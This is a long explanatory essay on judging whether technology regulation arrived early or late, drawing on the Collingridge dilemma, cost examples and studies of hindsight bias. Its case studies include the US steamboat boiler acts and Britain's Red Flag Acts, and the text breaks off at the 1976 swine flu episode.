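# Judging after the fact whether technology regulation arrived early or late

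## Why the timing of technology rules is disputed

People often disagree about whether governments regulated a technology too early or too late. One common view is that they regulated social media too late, after platforms such as Facebook had become part of daily life for much of the world. Another is that governments, especially in Europe, regulated genetically modified (GM) crops too early, placing heavy rules on plants with laboratory-altered DNA before anyone had shown that they did harm.

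People who say that governments regulated a technology too early or too late are claiming that regulating it later or sooner would have done more good or less damage. They usually also claim that officials should have known better at the time. They seldom give evidence for either claim.

A technology's governance regime consists of the laws, official guidelines, funding conditions and binding self-imposed rules that apply to it at a given time. Anyone who dates regulation by statutes alone will sometimes miss when control began. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, gives the example of experiments meant to make lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals, which the United States stopped by suspending their funding.

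### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He wrote that people can control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that many who cite it go no further into his work.

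Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to redirect because it has few users and an unsettled design. Regulators face an information problem at this stage, however, because the technology's effects depend on which products firms will build from it, how many people will buy them, and how those people will change their habits. As the technology spreads, researchers can observe its effects and measure some of them. The same spread also brings investors with money at stake, workers with specialised skills, customers with settled routines, and infrastructure that suits the product as it is. Collingridge called this process entrenchment, and it makes the technology hard to change. By the time the harm is plain, anyone who wants to act on it has a power problem.

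Driverless cars are an example of the dilemma at its early stage. Schippl (2024), in *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles*, describes two futures for them. They could become comfortable private vehicles that draw passengers away from buses and trains, leading operators to cut services and lose still more passengers. Or they could run as shared shuttles, cheap to operate without a driver, and extend public transport into rural areas. Planners cannot tell which will happen, and either pattern would reinforce itself once established. Yet Schippl doubts that missing knowledge is the main obstacle in Germany. Germans disagree about what their transport system is for, and even a perfect forecast would not settle that disagreement. Some regard car traffic as an environmental harm to avoid, while others can hardly imagine mobility without their own car.

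Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions in the argument, about time, knowledge and power, and doubt all three. The first is that a technology moves in one direction, from research through development to the market, and so has an early stage and a late one. The second is that regulators need a forecast of consequences and that no other kind of knowledge will do. The third is that control comes from outside, from politicians who can approve or forbid a technology, and not from the researchers and engineers who shape it from within. Liebert and Schmidt argue that much modern research starts from a practical purpose, so people can debate that purpose at the outset, before there are any consequences to forecast, and scientists can take part in the steering. They also remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and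 "late" mean, which makes it hard to use his dilemma to judge the timing of a rule.

Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma hopeless, and recommended technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct.

### The pacing problem

A related and looser idea is the pacing problem, the claim that law moves more slowly than technology. The writer Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who quoted Downes on the blog Technology Liberation Front in 2018, named three causes. Cheap computing lets inventors keep combining old tools into new ones, consumers adapt to each new technology quickly and expect the next, and governments have become worse at adapting.

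Thierer considers the Collingridge dilemma little more than a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a legislature that could pass a law overnight would avoid the pacing problem and still not know what the law should contain.

Regulation is indeed slow in some places. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how American agencies must produce cost-benefit analyses, satisfy several reviewers and prepare for lawsuits before they can issue even routine rules. Legal scholars call the resulting rigidity ossification. A rule against one form of online deception may be useless by the time it takes effect, because the deceivers have switched to other methods.

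Scholars dispute whether "law lags behind technology" is a good general description. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to picturing law and technology as racing each other, each at a measurable stage of progress. Bennett Moses instead identifies four distinct legal problems: a new kind of conduct may call for a special law, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies to the conduct, an existing rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for an old rule may have disappeared. In the last three, the problem lies with rules already in force, so "the law came late" describes it badly. Many inventions cause no legal problems. The electric can opener, for example, required no change in the law. Aspray and Doty (2023), in *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?*, collect twelve arguments for the claim that technology outpaces policy and seven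 criticisms of it.

A law can also be slow to write without being late. The European Union spent several years drafting its AI Act, but one participant in the expert survey *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) observed that many people saw the law as rushed and too early.

### Which risks are hard to govern

Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, points out that industrial democracies have brought technological risks under adequate control many times, which could not have happened if Collingridge's dilemma held without exception. He instead treats knowledge and control as two conditions that vary from one kind of risk to another. He finds three types of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have managed badly or only after long conflict.

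| Type of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: new technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good: the harm comes from known materials and energy flows | Contested at first, stronger as use grows | Air pollutants from combustion, industrial waste |
| Easier: complex systems with precaution built in | Weak: severe failures are rare and have tangled causes | Strong: few sites or standard designs, expert operators, backup safety layers | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
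| Easier: extreme risks from research itself | Very weak | Strong: funders can set conditions or stop the work | Early experiments in splicing DNA, particle colliders |
| Harder: newly discovered mechanism of harm | Weak: experts disagree at first | Weak: the product is already in wide use | Damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons |
| Harder: harm that depends on how people respond | Weak until behaviour has adjusted | Weak: rules must reach millions of users and may touch their liberties | Smartphones and social media |
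| Harder: loosely defined technologies | Weak: one name covers many activities | Weak: rules cover too much or too little, or are easy to evade | GM organisms, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence |

Parson judges that most of the regulatory successes of the past forty years involved familiar mechanisms. If a new factory process burns fuel or discharges waste, chemists can predict where the pollutants will go and what they will do. New technologies therefore often lack the unknown risks that Collingridge's information problem assumes. Rules still come late. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", Parson writes, and the cleanup follows because the case for control gets easier to win as the number of cars grows. He counts catching up as success only where the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible loss in nature.

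Nuclear power is the more surprising entry among the successes, since Collingridge saw it as the strongest example of his dilemma. Parson compares the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, with roughly 35 deaths soon afterwards and about 4,000 projected from cancer, with an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone from the pollution of American coal-fired power stations. Engineers did not fully understand how reactors might fail, so they built in many layers of protection, and almost nobody opposed strict safety itself. Parson does not take the low death toll as proof of success, since a few decades may be too short to test for very rare disasters, and waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain unsolved.

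Social media and GM organisms both fall among Parson's harder types. The effects of social media depend on how its users behave, so good evidence about them could hardly exist before a great many people had joined. "Genetically modified" covers varied products and techniques, and a person who calls the rules premature may have one of them in mind while an opponent is thinking of another. Parson offers his types as illustrations, not a complete classification, and he sorted the cases knowing how most of them had turned out. The types are better at explaining past trouble than at predicting which new technology will cause it.

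### Precaution and permission

Two standing camps have formed around these difficulties, and each takes one half of Collingridge's dilemma as the greater danger.

People who fear that rules will come too late worry most that a technology will become entrenched first. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale University, wants "upstream" governance, meaning control over how developers introduce a technology, because rules achieve less once the technology is established or something has gone badly wrong. The legal scholar Nathan Cortez has also defended early and well-timed intervention. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that once firms use a system in critical infrastructure, people may recognise its faults only after serious harm.

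The camp's best-known idea is the precautionary principle. Under its strong form, which Thierer attacks, governments should curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers prove that it will do no harm. Developers can never fully meet this standard, since nobody can prove the absence of all harm. The weak form requires only that governments not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. It appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. Parson's own proposal is close to the weak form. Where the stakes are high, he would have governments adopt controls before they know exactly which controls they want, then tighten or loosen them as evidence comes in. He concedes that this would shift authority from elected bodies to technical experts.

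Those who fear premature rules start from the opposite default, which Thierer calls permissionless innovation. People may develop and sell new things without asking first, and anyone who wants to stop them must justify doing so. Thierer says advocates of early control raise alarms but rarely offer a blueprint. Dickinson argues more fully that legislators cannot gather the scattered and changing information a good rule would need. Large firms also shape the rules and can afford to comply with them, while small rivals cannot. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. New technologies would still be subject to law without prior approval, because the general law of fraud, negligence and contract already covers them and judges can extend it case by case.

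Dickinson's strongest point is that rules become entrenched too. The United States Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the 1980s to address a narrow problem. By 2021 prosecutors were reading it so broadly that, in the Supreme Court's view, using a pseudonym on Facebook could have become a crime. The Court rejected that reading by six votes to three, after lower courts had disagreed for decades. An early rule therefore has its own version of the power problem, and the advice to act early, while change is easy, holds only if the rule itself stays easy to change.

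The two camps take different lessons from history, largely because they pick different cases. Dickinson cites the printing press, novels, comic books, radio and video games, which caused far more fear than harm, and concludes that progress has not been a story of disasters averted by early legislation. Parson cites smog, pesticides and the ozone layer, where the harm was real and people learned of it late. His nuclear example also counts directly against Dickinson's conclusion, since heavy precaution came first and few deaths followed. Parson notes that harm from new technology tends to be diffuse, delayed and collective. Lawsuits work best when one injured person can identify one culprit, so the courts do not suit every danger.

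### Judging by what people knew and by what happened

Part of the dispute is about how to judge decisions in general. An ex ante judgement rates a decision only by what people could reasonably have known when they made it, while an ex post judgement rates it by how things turned out. A household that buys fire insurance and never has a fire made a sensible choice ex ante but wasted its money ex post.

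A decision about a technology can be right when judged by its outcome (ex post) but wrong when judged by what was known at the time (ex ante), or the reverse. Before new particle colliders began work at Brookhaven and CERN, a few experts thought that collisions between heavy nuclei might conceivably set off an event that would destroy the Earth. Others called this highly implausible or impossible. Specialists assessed the risk, the colliders ran, and the Earth survived, so the decision to go ahead was correct ex post. Whether it was correct ex ante depends on the quality of the assessment, and Parson leaves open the possibility that, with so little known, the assessment was a ritual and humanity was lucky. The reverse can happen in nuclear safety. Engineers with perfect knowledge might have left out some of the protective layers as needless, but the layers were reasonable given what was known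 when they were designed.

People who say that governments regulated social media too late often point to harms that came to light afterwards, and then blame the legislators of the time. The harms are ex post evidence, but blaming the legislators requires evidence about what they could have known. Similarly, many years of harmless harvests would support the claim that strict rules on GM crops turned out to be unnecessary, but would not show that the first regulators were foolish to write them, since those regulators had no such harvests to study.

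## What "early", "late" and "timely" can mean

A rule is early or late only relative to something else. One person might call a safety law late because people had already died when it passed, while another calls it early because nobody yet knew how to write a good one, and both may have their facts right.

### Four reference points

People who argue about timing usually measure from one of four points: the first harm, the first credible warning, the technology's entrenchment, or when the regulator became able to write and enforce the rule. Steamboats in the United States show how far apart these points can be. Their boilers often exploded, killing passengers and crew. Congress passed its first law on the subject in 1838 and a much stricter one in 1852.

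The first harm is the easiest point to date, but it is also the hardest standard for a rule to meet, because a rule made before any harm has to rest on forecasts. By this measure the 1838 act was very late. *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports* gives a death toll of more than two thousand Americans by that year.

A warning is credible if it comes from people with relevant knowledge and gives reasons that officials could check. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a city council's expert panel recommended two safety valves on each boat, one of them locked against tampering, and boiler tests much like those gunmakers used on barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice, which came before Alabama passed the first state law on steamboat safety in 1826. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) recounts that a congressional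 committee reported a bill in 1824, after the boiler of the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor, but the bill died amid other business. President Andrew Jackson asked for a law in 1833 and got none. The date of the first credible warning matters most for blame, since it marks when officials could have known.

Entrenchment, the late stage in the Collingridge dilemma, is gradual and has no exact date. Whether a technology is too entrenched for a rule depends on what the rule would have to change. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that passengers and crews travelled about 50 million miles on the western rivers in 1825, 594 million in 1838 and 2 billion in 1852. The standard engine reached its mature form at the end of the 1830s, so the 1838 act came at about the time the design settled and the 1852 act came well after. Yet the accident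 rates below suggest that the 1852 act did far more good. One likely reason is that western steamboats were on average only three to three and a half years old, so new boats soon replaced old ones. Owners could also fit a second safety valve without redesigning the engine.

The regulator's ability includes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, according to Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*. In 1832 a committee of the House of Representatives doubted that Congress knew enough to specify how to build a steamboat. A popular theory was that water inside an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's researchers blew up test boilers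 in a quarry and disproved the theory. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and confusion about the causes persisted until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents circulated 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one. The government also had no corps of boiler inspectors in 1838, so Congress acted early relative to its ability to enforce a good rule.

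So the 1838 act was late in that it came after the first harm and the first warning, but early in that it came before the government was able to regulate. Governments can bring forward the point at which they are able to regulate, unlike the dates of the first harm and the first warning. The Franklin Institute study, often described as the first federal research grant, was an attempt to do so. A government that says it cannot yet regulate may face a real obstacle, or it may have failed to fund the research and staff that would remove it.

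One reasonable meaning of "timely" is that the rule arrives after the regulator can make it work and before the technology becomes too hard to change. Sometimes no such period exists because the technology becomes entrenched first, and the regulator cannot escape Collingridge's dilemma.

### A worked example over 20 years

The choice also depends on probability. Suppose a new technology is dangerous with probability *p*. In year 5 everyone learns whether it is, and if so, it does harm worth 10 a year from then on. A rule costs 1 a year, in the same units. A legislature that adopts the rule in year 0 prevents all the harm. One that waits cannot get a rule into force until year 8, and by then the technology is so entrenched that the rule only halves the harm.

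| Choice | Total cost if the danger is real | Total cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Act in year 0, repeal in year 5 if the danger proves unreal | 20 | 5 |
| Act in year 0, never repeal | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 102 | 0 |

The 102 consists of three years of full harm (30), twelve years of half harm (60) and twelve years of the rule's own cost (12). The average cost of waiting is therefore 102*p*. Acting early with the option of repeal costs 20*p* + 5(1 − *p*) on average, or 5 + 15*p*. Acting early therefore costs less on average if *p*, the chance that the danger is real, is more than 5/87, or about 6%. If the legislature would never repeal the rule, acting early costs 20 whether or not the danger is real, and *p* must exceed 20/102, or about 20%.

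If a danger has a 10% chance of being real and a rule can be repealed, acting early costs 6.5 on average and waiting costs 10.2, so a rule in year 0 is timely given what people know. Nine times out of ten, however, the danger will turn out not to exist, and critics can truthfully say that the rule cost 5 and prevented nothing. If the rule can't be repealed, waiting is better, at an average cost of 10.2 against 20. But one time in ten, a legislature that sensibly waited will face a cost of 102, and people will say that it acted too late. In both cases, the ex post judgement differs from the ex ante one even though nobody made a mistake.

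The danger, the evidence and the rule's yearly cost are the same whether or not the legislature is willing to repeal the rule, but that difference alone moves the threshold between prudent and premature from 6% to 20%. Anyone who calls a rule too early should therefore say how hard it would have been to repeal.

In this example, the case for acting early depends entirely on entrenchment and the three-year delay. If a rule in year 8 worked as well as one in year 0, the loss from waiting would be 42 instead of 102, and acting early would be the better choice only if the probability of danger were at least about 19% with repeal or 48% without. If the legislature could also act in year 5, as soon as the truth came out, the loss from waiting would be only 15 even when the danger was real, and waiting would be better at every probability.

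Real cases are less tidy than the example, which assumes that people learn the truth in year 5 whether or not a rule is in force. A rule that prevents all harm may also prevent anyone from seeing that the danger was real. The example also puts harm and the cost of regulation on one scale, which people often dispute. The largest difficulty is estimating *p*. For a new technology, experts' estimates may easily range from below 6% to above 20%, in which case people who agree on every other number will still disagree about whether to act.

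### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered projects such as building on wild land, where the damage is permanent and its future cost is uncertain, but waiting keeps the option to build later. They concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict such an activity to some degree. The French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

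Quasi-option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing when the ignorance cannot be resolved. The need for more evidence is therefore a good reason to postpone a decision only if someone is gathering that evidence.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning seems to favour early rules wherever a technology might do lasting damage. But rules can also impose sunk costs, which are a reason to wait. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of power companies that must install equipment to clean their smoke and cannot recover the money if the pollution later proves harmless. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which only compares a policy's expected benefits with its expected costs,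 ignores both the reason to act early and the reason to wait.

The MIT economist Pindyck illustrates the conflict with a numerical example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001). A pollutant builds up by 300,000 tons a year, and each ton costs society $20 for every year it remains. A policy costing $2 billion would end the emissions permanently. In ten years people will learn whether the true damage is $10 or $30 a ton each year, which are equally likely. The expected benefit of acting now is $2.5 billion, so ordinary analysis favours it. But society does $87 million better by waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage is high.

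Pindyck then let the government reverse the policy after ten years and recover part of its cost. If it can recover 90%, acting now is worth $98 million more than waiting. If it can recover less than 62.5%, reversing the policy is not worthwhile even when the damage turns out to be low, so the right to reverse it is worth nothing. Longer-lasting pollution also favours acting now. When Pindyck halved the rate at which the pollutant decays and allowed no reversal, acting now was worth $162 million more than waiting.

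He also finds, against common intuition, that greater uncertainty is not always a reason for earlier rules. Suppose the damage will turn out to be either nothing or $40 a ton, so that the average stays the same but the worst case is worse. The advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. If the damage is high, society ends up adopting the policy under either plan. The gain from waiting comes from the other case, in which society learns that the pollution is harmless and saves the $2 billion.

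This holds in Pindyck's model partly because a policy adopted in year ten still stops all further emissions, so only the first decade's pollution cannot be undone. In the worked example above, a late rule is also only half as effective against later harm. Technologies that entrench quickly are closer to that example, and with them a bad surprise does much more harm.

Reversibility is also hard to judge in advance. A legislature may be free to repeal a law and still leave it in place for decades, as Congress did with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Pindyck notes that firms that expect a reversal will delay some of their spending, which makes more of the policy's cost recoverable. The same expectation may lead firms to comply less, so that the early rule prevents less harm.

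### A rule that was too weak: the steamboat acts

A rule can also fail because of its content, and people often blame its timing instead. The 1838 steamboat act required boat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. But federal judges chose the inspectors, who worked part-time and might know little about boilers. The owner paid the inspector $5 per inspection, and the act set no standard for a safe boiler. Congress relied mainly on punishment. A boiler explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and careless officers could face trial for manslaughter. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

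The 1852 act required a yearly hydrostatic test, in which inspectors filled the boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure to see whether it held. It capped working pressure, required a locked safety valve and made engineers and pilots obtain licences. A board of supervising inspectors could write further rules.

Langlois and colleagues calculated yearly accident rates on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. The table gives averages of their figures over the five years on either side of each act.

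| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–1837, before the 1838 act | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1839–1843, after it | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1847–1851, before the 1852 act | 8.8 | 105 |
| 1853–1857, after it | 2.4 | 19 |

These numbers alone make both acts look like successes because they don't separate the acts' effects from an earlier trend. Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, as builders improved their boilers and crews learned to handle them. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, the age of the fleet and crowding, they found no measurable effect of the 1838 act and a large effect of the 1852 act. They also tested two false dates, 1848 and 1850, and found no significant change at either.

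They then projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 act. The projected rate was 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860, while the actual rate was 2.2 in both years. The gap had shrunk, so part of the act's effect was to bring forward improvements that were coming anyway. Even this estimate may overstate the act's effect, because shortly before 1852 many boats had adopted a separate pump that kept the boiler full while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. The analysis also has only eight years of data after the act.

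Simple counts of deaths are less reliable still. A Treasury report listed 1,571 deaths in the five years before the 1852 act and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the earlier figure is halved, deaths fell by about 60% while traffic was growing. Congress also tended to act after unusually bad periods, when some improvement was likely under any law. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act passed. A supporter of the act then boasted, in a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the act's first seven months, compared with more than 500 deaths in the same months of 1852.

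The 1852 act had gaps. By the end of the decade, boilers had become a smaller part of the danger. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted 474 deaths that year, only 80 of them from explosions. Enforcement also remained local. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler and was carrying more than 2,400 people, exploded near Memphis, killing more than 1,700 of them. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, blames overcrowding, corruption and lax inspection, and notes that the repair was illegal under existing law. In 1871 Congress put inspection under a central service with uniform qualifications for inspectors, and let it limit passenger numbers.

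There is much less evidence on the 1871 act, because the series of accident rates stops in 1860. Lindsey's evidence that the act worked is that Congress never again needed a major reform of steamboat safety. That may be because the act was good, or because passengers were moving to the railways.

Congress can fairly be said to have regulated steamboats too late, but an earlier date alone would have saved few lives. There is little reason to think the 1838 act, with its part-time inspectors and no standards, would have worked any better if Congress had passed it in 1824. The stronger complaint is about what the law required. In 1832 a House committee had drafted a bill that required hydrostatic tests every three months, but it did not press for the bill, and Congress waited another twenty years to require the test.

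### A rule that was too heavy: the Red Flag Acts

Britain made the opposite mistake with road vehicles. The Locomotive Act of 1865, the best known of the so-called Red Flag Acts, required every self-propelled vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It limited speed to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns. The rules followed fatal accidents, which members of Parliament cited. They had in mind steam engines weighing twelve to fourteen tons, some of them nine feet wide on twelve-foot roads. The horse-carriage and railway businesses, which stood to lose customers, also lobbied for strict limits.

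The act was early relative to the motor car, which did not yet exist, but not relative to the first harm. Carl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler introduced vehicles with internal combustion engines in Germany in the 1880s, and the British rules treated a one-ton car like a fourteen-ton traction engine. Parliament did not remove the flag requirement for cars and raise their speed limit to 14 miles per hour until 1896.

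Many writers have claimed that Britain lost its early lead in the car industry because of the acts. Lindsey repeats the claim but explicitly leaves it unproved. There is reason for some caution, because the flag rule may have discouraged steam vehicles for thirty years but could have held back petrol cars for only about ten, and German engineers might well have led anyway.

Judged by what people knew in 1865, only part of the law was foolish. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that engines would become so small. But one member, Acton Ayrton, told the House of Commons at the time that slow engines would obstruct traffic more than fast ones, and that ten miles per hour might be better than two in London. Parliament could also have limited the strictest rules to the heaviest vehicles. Lawmakers failed more clearly from the mid-1880s, when they could see light cars running on the Continent but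 kept the flag for another decade.

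## Hindsight bias, and what an outcome can prove

A modern reader who wants to judge Parliament by what its members knew in 1865 has to ignore what they know about the small cars that came later. Psychologists have found that people are bad at this, and that telling them to try harder helps little.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once one knows it happened. A critic with this bias misjudges the odds and believes that officials overlooked an obvious danger when the danger was unclear. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the result was partly luck. A critic can make this error even while knowing the odds exactly. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) gives the example of a father who bets half of his children's savings on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing. Calling the bet reckless if he loses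 and shrewd if he wins is outcome bias, because the odds were the same either way.

### The experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias for his doctorate in Jerusalem and published them in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that gave one of the four outcomes as the true one. For three of those groups, the sentence was false.

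Students who read no result gave the British a 34% chance of victory. Those who read that the British had won said the chance had been 57%. Fischhoff ran the test six times on four events, with 24 reported outcomes in all. In all 24 cases, students who believed the outcome had happened rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of importance, students who knew no result gave this sentence an average of 4.3, and students who believed that the British had won gave it 5.8. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, had noticed the same thing when studying Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." This makes it hard to say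 when the first credible warning of a harm appeared, because once people know about the harm, the warning that foretold it stands out from the other warnings and reassurances that officials were hearing.

Fischhoff then asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they had not known the result. On average, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. When he asked another group to guess the answers of students who had not known the result, the difference was 8.7 points. In a related study, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, people remembered giving higher odds than they really had.

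Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the founding work on outcome bias in 1988. In five studies, students rated other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The students knew everything the physician had known, including the 8%, so the result gave them no new information about the decision. They still rated the decision higher if the patient lived. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

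### The same flood, before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a decision much closer to regulation. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a 30-minute recording with slides, in which the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to employ an operator in winter, when ice stops the river traffic. Ice or debris could jam under the lowered bridge and flood the land upstream, and an operator could prevent this by raising it. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

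All the students heard the same six witnesses. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge. The dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years, but his retired predecessor thought it had happened four or five times in 40. Twenty-five students heard this evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided. The other 51 heard it at a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a barge had jammed under the bridge, flooding a bakery. The judge told them to estimate the probability of a flood from the information available when the city decided.

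At the hearing, 6 of the 25 students (24%) wanted the city to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of the 51 (57%) held the city liable for not having hired one.

About half of the students at the trial also heard instructions meant to correct the bias. The judge warned them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had come and that the operator had sat idle in a booth all winter. The instructions made almost no difference. Of the students who heard them, 14 of 25 (56%) found against the city, compared with 15 of 26 (58%) of those who did not.

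The study was small, and the students judged alone, while real jurors deliberate. A trial also invites blame more than a planning meeting does, but the students at the trial gave higher estimates of the flood's probability too, so they were probably not just keener to blame someone. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility that the students at the hearing were the ones who erred, because people underrate dangers that have not yet happened. Even so, a city that made a good-faith estimate beforehand would have faced a harsher standard afterwards.

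Other research suggests that hindsight bias is real but usually modest. A 1991 meta-analysis of 122 studies found a small average effect, and a 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found a small to medium one. By the 1991 estimate, the bias changes the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people when they judge an unfamiliar kind of case in which the event did happen. Judges may resist it better than jurors. In a study of 900 American judges, knowing what a police search had found did not affect their rulings on whether the search was lawful. In another study, though, federal magistrate judges overestimated how well they could have predicted the result of an appeal.

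Wittlin, who reviews this research, notes that hindsight bias is strongest in close cases, where it can change which view has majority support, and weaker where most people agree beforehand. Arguments about the timing of a rule tend to be close cases, since the evidence was usually mixed when officials had to decide.

### When an outcome is evidence

A fair critic should still consider outcomes. Wittlin points out that bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, so a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision.

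In the American case *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer shot and killed a driver who, the officer said, had reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. The appeals court ruled that the jury should not have heard that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. Wittlin sides with the dissenting judges. An unarmed man is less likely to move as though drawing a gun, so the fact helps a jury decide whether the officer described the movement truthfully.

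An outcome supports one account over another to the extent that it was likelier under the first. Suppose scientists warn that a new technology is dangerous, and the warning is at first equally likely to be sound or unsound. With no rule in force, there is a 30% chance of serious harm within ten years if the warning is sound, and a 2% chance, from some other cause, if it is unsound. Out of 200 such warnings, 100 would be sound and 100 unsound. Harm would follow 30 of the sound warnings and 2 of the unsound ones. So if harm follows, the chance that the warning was sound is 30 out of 32, or about 94%.

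| What happened | Chance of this if the warning was sound | Chance of this if it was unsound | Resulting chance that it was sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, with no rule | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| No harm, with no rule | 70% | 98% | 42% |
| No harm, with a rule that halves the risk | 85% | 99% | 46% |
| No harm, with a fully effective rule | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Harm is therefore strong evidence that the warning was sound, but ten years without harm are only weak evidence that it was not, because even a sound warning would usually have been followed by ten such years. If a fully effective rule was in force, the absence of harm is no evidence either way. This causes the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention looks unnecessary in hindsight.

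A longer record is more informative. If no rule is in force and a real danger has the same independent chance of causing harm in each decade, the chance that the warning was sound falls to 16% after five decades without harm and 3% after ten. But if a danger takes 30 years to appear, as some cancers do, the absence of harm in the first decade or two is no real evidence against it.

The 94% is the chance that the warning was sound, given that harm followed, so even a figure that high does not show that officials should have acted. They had to decide beforehand, when the chance of harm was 16%, the average of 30% and 2%. In the earlier 20-year example, a 16% chance of danger justified a rule that the legislature could repeal, but not one that it would never repeal, and the later harm does not change either conclusion.

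Critics can learn more about officials from an outcome if they don't know what information the officials had. In the flood experiment, 5% and 15% were popular estimates of the yearly risk. Someone who thought these equally likely and then saw a flood in the first winter should now think 15% three times as likely as 5%. This changes the estimate of the river's risk but gives no reason to blame the city, because the students had already heard all the evidence that the planners had. But if a manufacturer has kept its safety tests secret and its product then injures people, the injuries make it more likely that the tests had gone badly.

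The kind of harm matters as well. Wittlin compares two bad outcomes of surgery, a heart attack and a sponge left inside the patient. The heart attack is worse for the patient, but the sponge is far stronger evidence of carelessness, since careful surgeons almost never leave one behind. Similarly, a harm supports a warning most when it happens in the way the warning described. For example, drownings after steamboat collisions did not prove that the critics of boilers were right.

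### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, and one died. Laboratories found that about a dozen of them had caught a swine flu virus similar to the one scientists blamed for the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had been exposed. By March, doctors had searched elsewhere and found no sign of the virus spreading between people.

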